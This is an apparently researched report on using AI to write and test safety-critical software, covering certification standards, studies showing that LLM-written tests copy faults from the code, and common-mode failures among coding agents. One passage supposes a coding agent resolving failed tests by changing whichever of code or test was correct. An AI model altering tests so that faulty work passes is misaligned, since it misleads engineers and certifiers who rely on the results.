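Two industry standards are also in preparation. EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE are writing ED-324/ARP6983, which the FAA describes as a standard for assuring the safety of learned AI. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, a set of slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, gives the end of 2026 as the standard's planned publication date. The slides also list ISO/IEC 22440, a draft international standard on functional safety and AI with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. This standard is not specific to aviation, and aviation authorities would have to accept it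 before a company could use it in place of DO-330.

The FAA has no separate procedure for AI-written code or tests. Its 2024 roadmap makes language models for software development, testing and traceability a high research priority, but warns that they can invent material or fail to follow the rules. The FAA also planned to draft a policy statement by the end of 2024 telling companies to disclose early if they used AI in their systems or to prepare documents. In September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts. *BWB and AI*, by the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions, reports that no FAA rule or circular covers AI-based aircraft design, and that such designs must meet the existing requirements. For software, that means DO-178C and DO-330 or an equivalent method.

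### How avionics companies use AI

There is little public evidence of AI use in avionics software. JDA Solutions' *TC process merits faster processing; AI can help with speed* reports that Boeing, Airbus, GE and Pratt & Whitney use AI to speed up aircraft and engine development. But this could mean anything from simulating airflow to drafting documents, so it does not establish that any of them use AI to write flight software.

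More detailed accounts come from smaller companies and describe tools that people supervise. In *Automated AI-Driven Code Repair*, Fonseca, Nunes and Silva (2025) present a code-repair tool that Critical Software had tried out. They call it an exploratory prototype, did not use it in production, and warn against assuming that it complies with any standard. Seres lists tasks that language models can at least partly automate, including analyzing requirements and writing and reviewing code and tests. He recommends labeling everything an AI produces and recording whether a person has reviewed it, so that the AI can remain an unqualified tool. According to Ryan, Xcert AI, one of the ten finalists in a competition that EASA held in September 2026, helps engineers work through certification requirements.

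No avionics company appears to have publicly described certified Level A software for which an AI wrote both the code and the tests without full human review. That isn't strong evidence that companies avoid AI. The detailed accounts from Critical Software and Astra Labs date from September 2025, and coding agents have improved much since then. Companies must tell the certification authority which tools they plan to qualify, but those plans are usually confidential. A company whose engineers verify all of an AI's output has no tool qualification to announce. This use of AI is the more common one, but it may be harder for outsiders to see, and its safety depends on how well the engineers check the work.

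## Tests that repeat the mistakes in the code

DO-178C requires tests to be based on the requirements, so that a test fails if the programmer misread a requirement. Many AI test generators instead start from the finished code and write tests that match what it does. If the code is wrong, the expected results are often wrong in the same way, and the tests pass.

### How a fault gets into the expected result

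In *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, Mathews and Nagappan (2024) showed GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, a function called `find_sum` that should add two numbers but also adds 1 to the result. Copilot wrote five checks that the faulty function passes, including one that expects the sum of 1 and 2 to be 4.

The function's name makes its purpose fairly clear, but the code shows much more specifically what it returns. A language model generates each word based on the preceding text, so a faulty line in that text makes a matching expected result more likely. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) measured this effect using tests that expect the faulty result. It compared the probability a model assigned to these tests after the faulty code and after the corrected code. For DeepSeek-V3,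 the faulty code made each word or word fragment about 10% more probable on average, and this effect compounds over a whole test.

Developers built many test generators for regression testing, where tests should copy the code's behavior. Copying becomes a problem when a team uses the same tools to check whether new code is correct.

Some tools make the problem worse by rejecting tests that fail. Mathews and Nagappan ran three tools on 287 faulty programs written by students. Copilot kept every test it generated, and for 194 of the programs (68%) its tests correctly failed on the faulty version and passed on a correct one. CoverAgent, which discards any test that fails on the current code, threw out 470 tests that would have exposed a fault. Of its final test suites, 60% passed on the faulty program and failed on the correct one. CoverUp, which asks the model to repair failing tests, discarded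 400 useful tests and produced suites for only 91 programs. Of those suites, 68% checked for the faulty behavior as if it were correct.

The researchers also tested the tools on a real fault from SymPy, a mathematics library that had the wrong Morse code for the digit 1 for more than three years. Both CoverAgent and CoverUp discarded the tests that encoded a 1. Both tools were working as their designers intended.

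### Triggering a fault and detecting it

The ice-caption code from the avionics example shows why running the faulty code is not enough. The caption should light when exactly one detector reports ice in flight.

```python
def ice_disagree(left, right, in_flight):
    return (left or right) and in_flight   # wrong if both report ice

# Passes; does not trigger the fault
assert ice_disagree(True, False, True) == True

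# Passes; triggers the fault but approves it
assert ice_disagree(True, True, True) == True

# Fails; triggers the fault and detects it
assert ice_disagree(True, True, True) == False
```

The last two tests run the same code with the same inputs. They differ only in the expected result, which came from the code in one test and from the requirement in the other.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, define the two ideas formally. Let f be the faulty program, p the correct program and t a test:

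triggered(f, t) ⇔ output(f, t) ≠ output(p, t)

detected(f, t) ⇔ triggered(f, t) and output(f, t) ≠ oracle(t)

A test suite with perfect oracles would detect every fault it triggered. Any gap between the rate at which a suite triggers faults and the rate at which it detects them therefore comes from missing or wrong expected results.

Mutation testing is a common way to judge a test suite when nobody knows where the real faults are. A tool makes many small changes to the program, such as replacing "or" with "and", and runs the tests on each changed version, called a mutant. A test "kills" a mutant if its outcome differs from its outcome on the original program. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills, leaving out those that behave exactly like the original:

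mutation score = killed mutants / (killed mutants + surviving mutants)

The mutation score measures whether the tests would detect a change in the code, which coverage does not. But it treats the existing program as correct, so when the code is faulty, tests can raise the score by rejecting a correct version. If the tool changes "or" in the caption code to "is different from", for example, the mutant is the correct program. The test that expects the faulty behavior passes on the original and fails on this mutant, so it kills the mutant and raises the score.

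### Tests written with and without the code

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the effect of showing a model the faulty code. They used five models and three public collections of Python problems: HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. Each problem comes with a description, a correct solution and a set of tests. The problems in BigCodeBench are the most realistic and often require external software libraries.

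Each model wrote ten programs per problem from the description. The researchers kept the programs that ran but gave at least one wrong answer. They then removed any that failed more than half of the supplied tests and, for each problem, chose the one that failed the fewest. This left faults that a casual test would probably miss.

The models then wrote tests for these programs under several conditions. In one, a model received only the problem description, in a fresh conversation. In others, it received the faulty code, with or without the description. The researchers also imitated a session with a coding agent by asking for tests in a conversation that already contained the request for a program and the faulty program as the model's own answer. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct solution.

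Tests written after the faulty code in the same conversation detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. The table shows how many percentage points lower each model's detection rate was than with its own tests from the description alone.

| Model | Description and code together | Same conversation as the code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
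| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.7 | 7.9 |

All these losses were statistically significant. Step-by-step reasoning before answering did not clearly protect a model. GPT-5-mini used it and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did not, but their losses were about the same size.

Giving the models the description as well did not make up for showing them the code. Tests generated from both detected only 1.9 points more faults than tests generated from the code alone, and the difference was not significant for any model. The models apparently relied on the code when they had it.

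Three popular prompting methods also did not help. The researchers asked the models to summarize the code before testing it, to reason about the expected behavior first ("chain of thought"), or to question and correct their own tests afterwards ("chain of verification"). Detection stayed 13 to 16 points below that of tests written from the description alone. Showing the models the code and description together, without special instructions, had lowered detection by 13 points.

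The likely cause of the difference is the tests' expected results, although the researchers did not examine them directly. The number of tests, their coverage and the number of faults they triggered do not explain it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it questioned its own work and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set found more faults. The tests executed more than 95% of the lines in almost every arrangement that included the description. Tests from the description often triggered the fewest faults while detecting the most.

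To check whether the advantage depends on a good description, they repeated the MBPP experiment with three deliberately weakened versions of each description. Tests generated from these vaguer versions still detected 11 to 14 percentage points more of the faults than tests generated from the full description together with the faulty code.

The improvement from 14% to 25% is large in relative terms, but the faults that escape matter more for safety. Out of 100 hard faults, about 86 got past the tests written after the code, and 75 got past the tests written without it. Hiding the code prevents a model from copying a mistake, but the model can still misread the same sentence when it writes the code and again when it writes the tests.

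### Faults that tests reach but do not report

Hamidi and colleagues used the same five models to examine whether thorough-looking test suites catch faults in AI-written code. The models wrote 233,300 Python programs for problems from four collections. They worked from both the original problem descriptions and versions with deliberate defects, such as ambiguity or missing information, which made faults more common and more varied.

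The researchers compared each program with a correct solution and found 73,785 faulty ones. They excluded 43,272 as easy to catch because more than a quarter of the available tests triggered the fault. From the remaining 30,513, they kept only the program whose fault was hardest to catch for each problem and model, which left 6,066.

For each fault, they then built test suites from a pool of AI-written tests. They picked tests at random and kept those that increased statement coverage, until the suite covered as many statements as the whole pool. They did this 100 times and repeated the process for branch coverage (also called decision coverage) and mutation score.

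On average, suites chosen for statement coverage triggered 33% of the faults, those chosen for branch coverage triggered 39%, and those chosen for mutation score triggered 32%. But all three kinds of suite detected only 1–2%. The gap was widest for GPT-5-mini on BigCodeBench, where the suites triggered about 80% of the faults and detected about 1%. Running the whole pool of tests raised detection only slightly, to 3–8% depending on the collection.

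The models were therefore fairly good at finding inputs that exposed a fault, but they usually recorded the faulty output as the expected output. A team looking only at coverage, or even at the mutation score, would see nothing wrong. The choice among the three measures made little practical difference, and mutation testing takes much more computing than the other two.

Hamidi and colleagues found a much lower detection rate (1–2%) than Konstantinou and colleagues (14%), partly because they chose harder faults. The test generator may also have contributed. Both teams used LLM-Plain, a simple tool that sends invalid tests back to the model for repair. Konstantinou and colleagues changed it to repair only tests that would not compile, while Hamidi and colleagues kept the default settings. If the default also "repairs" tests that fail on the faulty program, it removes the tests that would have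 caught the fault, as CoverUp did.

Hamidi and colleagues then tried to improve the oracles. They took the tests that had triggered a fault, removed the expected results and asked a model to write new ones from the problem description, without showing it the code. Detection rose by 6.6 points on average, and from 1% to 29% in the best case, GPT-5-mini on BigCodeBench.

This improvement appeared only in the suites chosen by mutation score. The figures for the other suites did not change, which the researchers attribute to the inputs staying the same. Unchanged inputs explain why coverage stayed the same, but better expected results should improve detection however the inputs were chosen. The 6.6 points are therefore best treated as a rough estimate. Even so, most of the faults went undetected when the model had both an input that revealed the fault and a description of the right behavior.

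The researchers set aside the large group of "easy" faults because almost any testing would reveal them. However, they judged this by whether tests triggered the faults, using a correct program for comparison. A real project has no such program, so if the expected results come from the code being tested, a fault that every test triggers can still go undetected.

### Ordinary faults and real projects

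For faults that nobody selected for difficulty, the results are much better. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, made the first systematic measurement, with 11 older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. They used 470 small Python problems and picked a faulty AI-written program for each at random. Averaged over the three collections of problems, the models detected these shares of the faults:

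| What the model received | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| Description only | 69% |
| Description and faulty code | 63% |
| Faulty code only | 42% |

Here the description offset most of the harm done by the faulty code, but in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues it offset almost none. The difference may be due to how hard the faults were to detect. A model can detect that an obviously wrong program conflicts with the description, but a program that fails in one unusual case looks like a reasonable interpretation of the description.

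Huang and colleagues' figures also help a team decide whether to show the models its code when it doesn't know if that code is correct. The models wrote tests with the right expected result 74% of the time when given the description and correct code, 72% with the description alone, and 47% with the description and faulty code. Hiding the code therefore lowers the share by about 2 points if the code is right and raises it by about 25 if it is wrong. Correct code also helped the models write tests that caught more faults in other versions of the program (47% against 41%).

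Faulty code reduced the accuracy of a model's tests about half as much when the model had written that code itself. This result goes against the expectation that a model is most easily misled by its own work. However, accuracy here means the share of tests that were correct, not the share of faults detected, so the result is weak evidence for letting a model test its own programs.

Real software is harder for the models to test. Huang and colleagues also tried 993 faults from public Python projects. The models detected 13.5% after seeing the corrected code and 7.1% after seeing the faulty code, but these figures cover only 41 of the faults. For most of the others, the models wrote no correct tests, mainly because the code was too long for them.

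Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence, using newer and larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok-4, and 318 faulty pieces of code from 17 real Java projects. In one piece of code, a function should treat two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same characters, even if the program stores them in different formats. The faulty version treats them as different, and a model that saw it wrote a test that counts this result as correct.

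Zhao and colleagues call a test "misguided" if it passes on the faulty code and fails on the corrected code. They criticize Huang and colleagues for treating every test that passes on faulty code as a sign that the code misled the model. More than 90% of such tests also pass on the corrected code, because the two versions usually behave alike. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't affect Huang and colleagues' detection figures.

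Under the stricter definition, 3.8% of the tests written from faulty code were misguided, compared with 0.5% of those written from corrected code. Only 3.0% of the tests written from faulty code exposed the fault, compared with 8.5% of those written from corrected code. On average, the models caught the fault in 45 of the 318 pieces of code, or 14%, the same rate Konstantinou and colleagues found with small Python problems.

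Letting the models repair their tests did not solve the problem. After three rounds of repair in which they could see the faulty code, the models had added about 18 tests that exposed a fault and 32 whose expected results matched faulty behavior.

### Recovering the requirement from faulty code

Many programs have no written requirement for each function, so Zhao and colleagues asked the models to infer one. A model read the faulty code, wrote a short description of what the function was probably meant to do, and then wrote tests from that description alone. When the researchers also told it to look for logical errors and missing safeguards first, the average number of faults caught rose from 45 to 87, which was 27% of all the faults.

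Removing the code was essential. When the researchers left it in the request beside the new description, the models caught only 52 faults. This is consistent with Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, where the summarizing method failed and the models could also still see the code.

The researchers read all 636 descriptions written by two of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions gave the correct behavior in 62% of cases and repeated the fault in 15%. For Qwen3-Coder-Plus, the figures were 47% and 21%. These results may be too favorable, since the faults come from Defects4J, a public collection that is probably in the models' training data. A model might have reproduced a correction from that data instead of working it out.

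*Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2026) reduced that risk by using 36 Java faults that dated from after the models were trained. The models were given an input that triggered each fault, so they only had to write the expected result, called the oracle. With the test input alone, 41% of the oracles were correct. Adding the faulty function made no difference, but adding the whole class that contained it raised the share to 54%.

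Including more of the faulty code helped here, which seems to contradict the other studies. Part of the improvement came from more of the tests compiling. The surrounding code can also contain clues about its purpose. In one example, a comment describes a "deep copy", which later changes to the original can't affect, but the code below it makes a copy that those changes can affect. Such a comment works as a small requirement, but a coding agent that writes both the comment and the code could make the same mistake in both.

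For safety-critical software, an inferred requirement is a poor substitute for a written one. A team that follows DO-178C can give the model its written requirements and leave out the code. The Java results are more useful for older software whose requirements are missing or out of date, if an engineer checks each inferred requirement before anyone relies on it.

### Comparisons with human testers

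Human testers might do no better than detecting 14% or 25% of the same hard faults. None of the experiments described so far gave those faults to people under the same conditions.

*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares AI and human tests on 29 real faults from Python projects. Tests by Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 69% of the faults, while the projects' existing human tests caught 17%. However, the model had received a description of each fault and its fix, while the human testers had written general tests before the fault was known, or without reference to it. Faults recorded in a project's history have also usually got past its existing tests, so using them for the comparison tends to lower the human score.

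The researchers acknowledge most of this and conclude only that a model can write a good test to keep a fault from returning once developers have found and fixed it. Most software defects in the FDA's old recall figures came from later changes, which suggests that such tests are valuable. But the experiment does not show that AI finds unknown faults better than people do, and the researchers expect its advantage to disappear without information about the fault. The AI-written tests also averaged 31 lines, compared with 10 for the human-written ones, so reviewers have about three times as much to read.

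The experiment adds to the evidence against using coverage to measure test quality. The AI tests covered 88.5% of the lines and the human tests 84.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet one set caught four times as many faults as the other.

*Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?* (Molinelli, Di Grazia et al., 2025) offers a fairer comparison, though on a different question. The study used 13,866 human-written oracles from 135 Java projects, all created after the models' training ended, and models wrote oracles for the same tests. The AI oracles reached a mutation score comparable to that of the human ones. This is good evidence that AI can write tests sensitive enough to protect working code, but weaker evidence about new code, because mutation scoring assumes the existing program is correct.

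### How far the results apply to safety-critical software

The low detection rates are for faults that researchers chose because they were hard, so they do not mean that AI tests miss 75% or 98% of all faults. The detection rates of 68% for Copilot on students' programs and 63% for Huang and colleagues' random faults are more typical of ordinary mistakes in small programs. Hard faults still matter more for an aircraft or a pump, because repeated reviews and tests remove most of the obvious mistakes. The faults that remain tend to appear only under unusual conditions, like the one that made the Therac-25 skip a check on every 256th pass.

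The findings are also limited by the choice of models. Konstantinou, Hamidi and their colleagues mostly used small, cheap models, and none of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Better models write fewer faulty programs (Sion and April's agent made no mistakes in 15 runs), and they may also notice more of the faults they are shown.

The evidence doesn't support relying on that second benefit, though. Zhao and colleagues found that the models that wrote the most fault-finding tests from corrected code also wrote the most misguided tests from faulty code. The correlation was 0.90 for the number of tests and 0.72 for their share of all tests. Huang and colleagues found no strong relationship between a model's programming ability and how easily faulty code misled it. Models that understand code better may reproduce its behavior more accurately in their tests, including its faults.

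Hiding the code can also produce faulty tests, which detection rates don't measure. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, about 28% of the tests written from the description alone had a wrong expected result or another error, so they would fail on correct code. An engineer has to decide whether each failure comes from the code or the test. If a coding agent makes that decision, it may change whichever one was correct. Safety-critical projects have requirements precise enough to settle many of these cases, and DO-178C already calls for an explanation of every failed test.

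The biggest gap in the evidence is that nearly all the programs studied were short Python functions or parts of ordinary Java projects. Much of the software in aircraft, cars and medical devices is written in C, C++ or Ada, and it often has to respond within milliseconds and control hardware directly. *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) notes that the usual benchmarks for AI test generation support only Python and largely neglect C and C++. *Library-Aware Doubles and Iterative Repair for Large Language Model-Generated Unit Tests* (2026) reports that only limited work on automated testing deals with firmware, the low-level software built into a device.

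Huang and colleagues ran a small check in C++ with an old model, GPT-3.5. All of the model's tests were correct for 34% of problems with correct code and 23% with faulty code. In Java, the figures were 81% and 71%. Faulty code lowered the share by about 10 percentage points in both languages, but the model did much worse in C++ even with correct code.

Engineers are already building test generators for embedded software. *EmbC-Test* (2026) describes one that looks up relevant project documents before writing tests for C code in safety-relevant devices. It warns that bad tests create false confidence there, and it recommends measuring more than coverage where possible. *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes HEPH, an NVIDIA system that writes tests for embedded C and C++ from requirement documents. Starting from the requirements should reduce the risk of copying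 faults from the code into the tests. But HEPH uses coverage reports after each round to decide what to test next, and in the Python experiments, coverage stayed above 95% while the tests missed most of the hard faults.

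## Why separate AI systems make the same mistakes

A test generator that has no access to the code can still misread the requirement in the same way as the system that wrote the code. A company might therefore have a different AI system write the tests, hoping for different mistakes. Engineers once similarly expected human programmers who worked separately to make unrelated mistakes. They wanted to avoid common-mode failures, in which two or more supposedly separate items fail on the same input or from the same cause.

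### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, several programmers or teams each write their own version of a program from one specification. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the method in 1978, borrowing the idea from hardware, where two working copies of a component can outvote a third that has broken. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are unrelated, a given pair will fail together on only one input in a million.

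By the mid-1980s, aircraft and railways were using simple forms of the method. The Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces on the wing, with two programs running on separate processors. The system disconnected if the programs' outputs differed too much. Railway signals in Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red when two programs disagreed.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They chose a simple anti-missile program that reads radar echoes as points on a plane, checks 15 conditions about them and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a version without discussing it with the others. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted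 it. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with the output of a separate, heavily tested version.

Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given how often each program failed, unrelated failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

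Many of these joint failures came from the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of those cases. Roughly half of the faults affected two or more versions. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined first all affected versions from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of these mistakes. The researchers didn't blame the specification, which they had already corrected using lessons from an earlier experiment.

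They suggested two explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. Alternatively, compilers and tests may remove the unusual faults and leave the shared ones. The second explanation is worrying for coding agents because they repeatedly run tests and correct their programs before finishing.

Avizienis and some of his former students objected that versions can fail independently if the teams follow a good enough development process, and cited their own experiments. Knight and Leveson's evidence also came from a single problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but they did not conclude that the method never works.

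### Identical backups on Ariane 5

Two copies of the same program give no protection against a fault in that program. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes an example from the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on June 4, 1996.

The rocket carried two units that measured its orientation and movement, with identical hardware and software. If the active unit failed, the main computer would switch to the backup. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the software in both units tried to store a number related to horizontal speed in 16 bits, but the number was above the maximum of 32,767. The backup shut itself down, and the active unit did the same 72 milliseconds later. The active unit's last output included diagnostic data, but the main computer treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket veered off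 course, broke up and exploded.

Most of the software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly than Ariane 5. Engineers had found seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to save computing time, because they believed those values could never get too large. The calculation that failed was useful only before liftoff.

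The board criticized a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. A backup makes sense for a part that wears out, because the second part is unlikely to break at the same moment, but a software fault is present in every copy from the start.

A second team's program might have saved the rocket if that team had protected the right variable. But the specification required the unit to shut down after any such error, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification. A second team that followed it could have written a program that failed in the same way, and a tester who relied on it would have had no reason to try the higher speeds.

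Two sessions of one AI model are more independent than the two Ariane units, because their answers can vary, but less independent than the two students, because they share all their training.

### Why separate versions fail together

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained how versions of a program can fail together even if their programmers have no contact.

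Imagine all the versions of a program that people might write from one specification. For any input x, let θ(x) be the share of those versions that fail on it, so θ is high for hard inputs and low for easy ones. If two people write their versions separately, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x) × θ(x). The chance that both fail on a randomly chosen input is the average of θ² over all inputs, written E[θ²]. The variance of θ measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and by definition it equals E[θ²] − E[θ]². It follows that

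P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the chance that a single version fails, so two versions that failed independently would fail together with probability E[θ]². Because a variance can't be negative, the actual joint failure rate is, on average, at least that high. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose half of all versions fail on 1% of the inputs and no version fails on the rest:

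- chance that one version fails: 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005
- chance that two fail together, if failures were independent: 0.005² = 0.000025
- actual chance that two fail together: 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025

Two versions of a program can fail on the same inputs even if neither was copied from the other. In a simple example, 1% of inputs are hard, and each version has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the rest. Each version therefore fails on 0.5% of all inputs, and if their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.0025%. The actual figure is 0.25%, which is 100 times higher, because when one version fails, the input must be a hard one, and the other version then has a 50% chance of failing too.

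Voting doesn't help in this example, because on a hard input at least two of three versions fail half the time, as often as a single version does. If 80% of versions failed on the hard inputs, a majority of three would fail about 90% of the time, so voting would make the system worse. Voting helps on inputs where only a few versions fail. If 10% fail, the majority is wrong less than 3% of the time.

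The same reasoning applies to AI if θ(x) is the chance that a model gets x wrong. If a frozen model always gives the same answer to the same request, θ is 0 or 1 for every input. Then θ² equals θ, and a second run fails whenever the first one does, like the two units on Ariane 5.

### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions come from one pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that teams develop by different methods. If an input x defeats a share θ_A(x) of the versions made by method A and θ_B(x) of those made by method B, then

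P(both fail) = E[θ_A × θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Suppose each method fails half the time on 1% of the inputs and never on the rest. If both methods have trouble with the same 1%, the two versions fail together with probability 0.0025, as before. If the two sets don't overlap, the versions never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently.

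*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* makes the same point about negative covariance and adds that the Eckhardt–Lee result is otherwise the worst case. Even so, using a different method doesn't always help. If method B is much weaker than method A, two versions made by A may fail together less often than one version made by each.

For AI, another supplier's model, another programming language or another prompt counts as a different method only if it changes which inputs are hard for the system to handle correctly.

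### A program and its oracle as two versions

A test oracle is in effect a second version of the program, because its author also has to work out the right result from the requirement. Knight and Leveson criticized a proposal that closely resembles AI testing. Some engineers of their time wanted to write two versions of a safety-critical program, run both on many inputs, and accept every matching result as correct. This would save people from working out the right answers, but it would also accept a wrong result whenever both versions made the same mistake.

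Suppose a project has 10,000 requirements, of which 100 are hard. Half of all readers misread any given hard requirement, always in the same way, and nobody misreads the others. The programmer will misread about 50. If the tester's mistakes were unrelated to the programmer's, the tests would probably catch all 50. But the same requirements are hard for both, so the tester will misread about half of those 50, and about 25 faults will pass the tests. The tests are still worth having because they catch the other 25, but a safety case that assumed independence would badly underestimate the number of faults that remain.

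If the code and the test are based on different misreadings, the test can still fail, as in the pump example, especially when the result is a number. A yes-or-no decision, such as whether to launch an interceptor or light the ice caption, has only one wrong answer, so two wrong results always match. All of this applies even if the tester never sees the code, and seeing it would make matters worse.

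### Missile-launch programs written by coding agents

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed all 200 acceptance tests. The researchers ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of their own reference program.

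| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs accepted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |

The agents' programs failed together 3.7 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and the students' programs about ten times as often. So this experiment gives no reason to think that a varied group of AI models shares more mistakes than a group of people. The comparison is loose, though, because the specification has been public for decades and the models may have learned from it. The models also came from several suppliers, and a company that used only one model would have less variety.

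One program makes the agents' results hard to interpret. It failed on 10,469 inputs, more than all the others combined, and without it the average number of failures per program would drop from 387 to about 173. It also makes the other programs' failures look more independent than they are, because it failed so often that it would account for roughly 85 of the 115 joint failures expected under independence. The 13 Pascal programs did not include it, and if their failures were independent, two or more of them would fail together on about 3 inputs. They did so on 419.

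Programs from different agents or in different programming languages often failed on the same inputs. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs. In 121 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of the 121, the two programs came from different agents.

The researchers also simulated voting for all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Ron and colleagues see this as strong evidence that the method is useful. Voting protected against the one very bad program, since no group failed on more than 419 inputs, but it did little about shared faults. Groups that failed did so on about 416 inputs on average, almost the maximum, which suggests that two of the three members usually had the same fault.

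### Choosing the wrong circle

Most of the shared failures came from two of the 15 launch conditions. Both depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

The points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) fit within a radius limit of 2.2. The smallest circle that encloses them is centered at (2, 0) and has a radius of 2. It passes through the first two points, and the third lies inside it, 1 unit from the center. No smaller circle would work, because the first two points are 4 units apart.

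The circle through all three points has its center at (2, −1.5). Its radius is the distance from there to (0, 0):

√(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5

A program that uses this circle reports that the points don't fit when they do. That result meets one of the two launch conditions, so the mistake can count toward firing an interceptor.

| Tester's method | Expected result | Faulty program's result | Outcome of the test |
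|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest enclosing circle | Points fit | Points don't fit | Fail: the team finds the fault |
| Circle through all three points | Points don't fit | Points don't fit | Pass: the fault remains |

The second tester has found an input that triggers the fault and has never seen the code, but still approves the wrong answer.

Even a tester who chose the right method could miss the fault. The two circles differ only if the points form a triangle with an angle greater than 90 degrees, so a test with an equilateral triangle, for example, would not reveal it. Even when the circles differ, the answer is wrong only if the limit falls between the two radii. Random testing is unlikely to help much. A fault that appears on 419 inputs in a million has only about an 8% chance of appearing in 200 tests, which is why so many faulty programs passed the acceptance tests.

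Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits two other conditions, where the specification allowed two ways of comparing angles that give different answers in very close cases. It is less convincing for the circle condition, because whether three points fit inside a circle has a single right answer, and the faulty programs used a familiar formula for a different circle. Clearer wording might not have prevented this error, but a worked example like the one above probably would have.

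### What voting gains on other problems

A single specification can't show how common such overlaps are. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems, for which twelve models wrote programs in five languages with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then compared which of the other tests the remaining programs failed.

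On average, 66% of the program pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 72%. This is a concern for safety-critical software, whose remaining faults tend to involve such inputs.

The researchers also estimated how much voting would improve reliability if failures were independent, then measured how much of that improvement it delivered.

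| Programs in the group | Groups of three | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 43% | 44% |
| All from the same model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |
| All in the same language | 37% | 37% |
| All from the same style of prompt | 41% | 42% |

The chance of passing every test for a problem rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.91 for a group of five. Using more than one model captured a much larger share of the possible gain. Changing the prompt made little difference, even though one of the three prompt styles asked for unconventional solutions. A company that tells one model to "think like an independent tester" may therefore not have created a different method in Littlewood and Miller's sense.

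No combination of models beat the best one working alone. OpenAI's GPT-OSS passed every test 98% of the time, while the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97%. In Ron and colleagues' study, all 11 accepted programs from Codex were free of failures, so adding programs from other agents could not have improved on them either. But a company can't always know in advance which system is best for its problem, and voting offers some protection against a bad choice.

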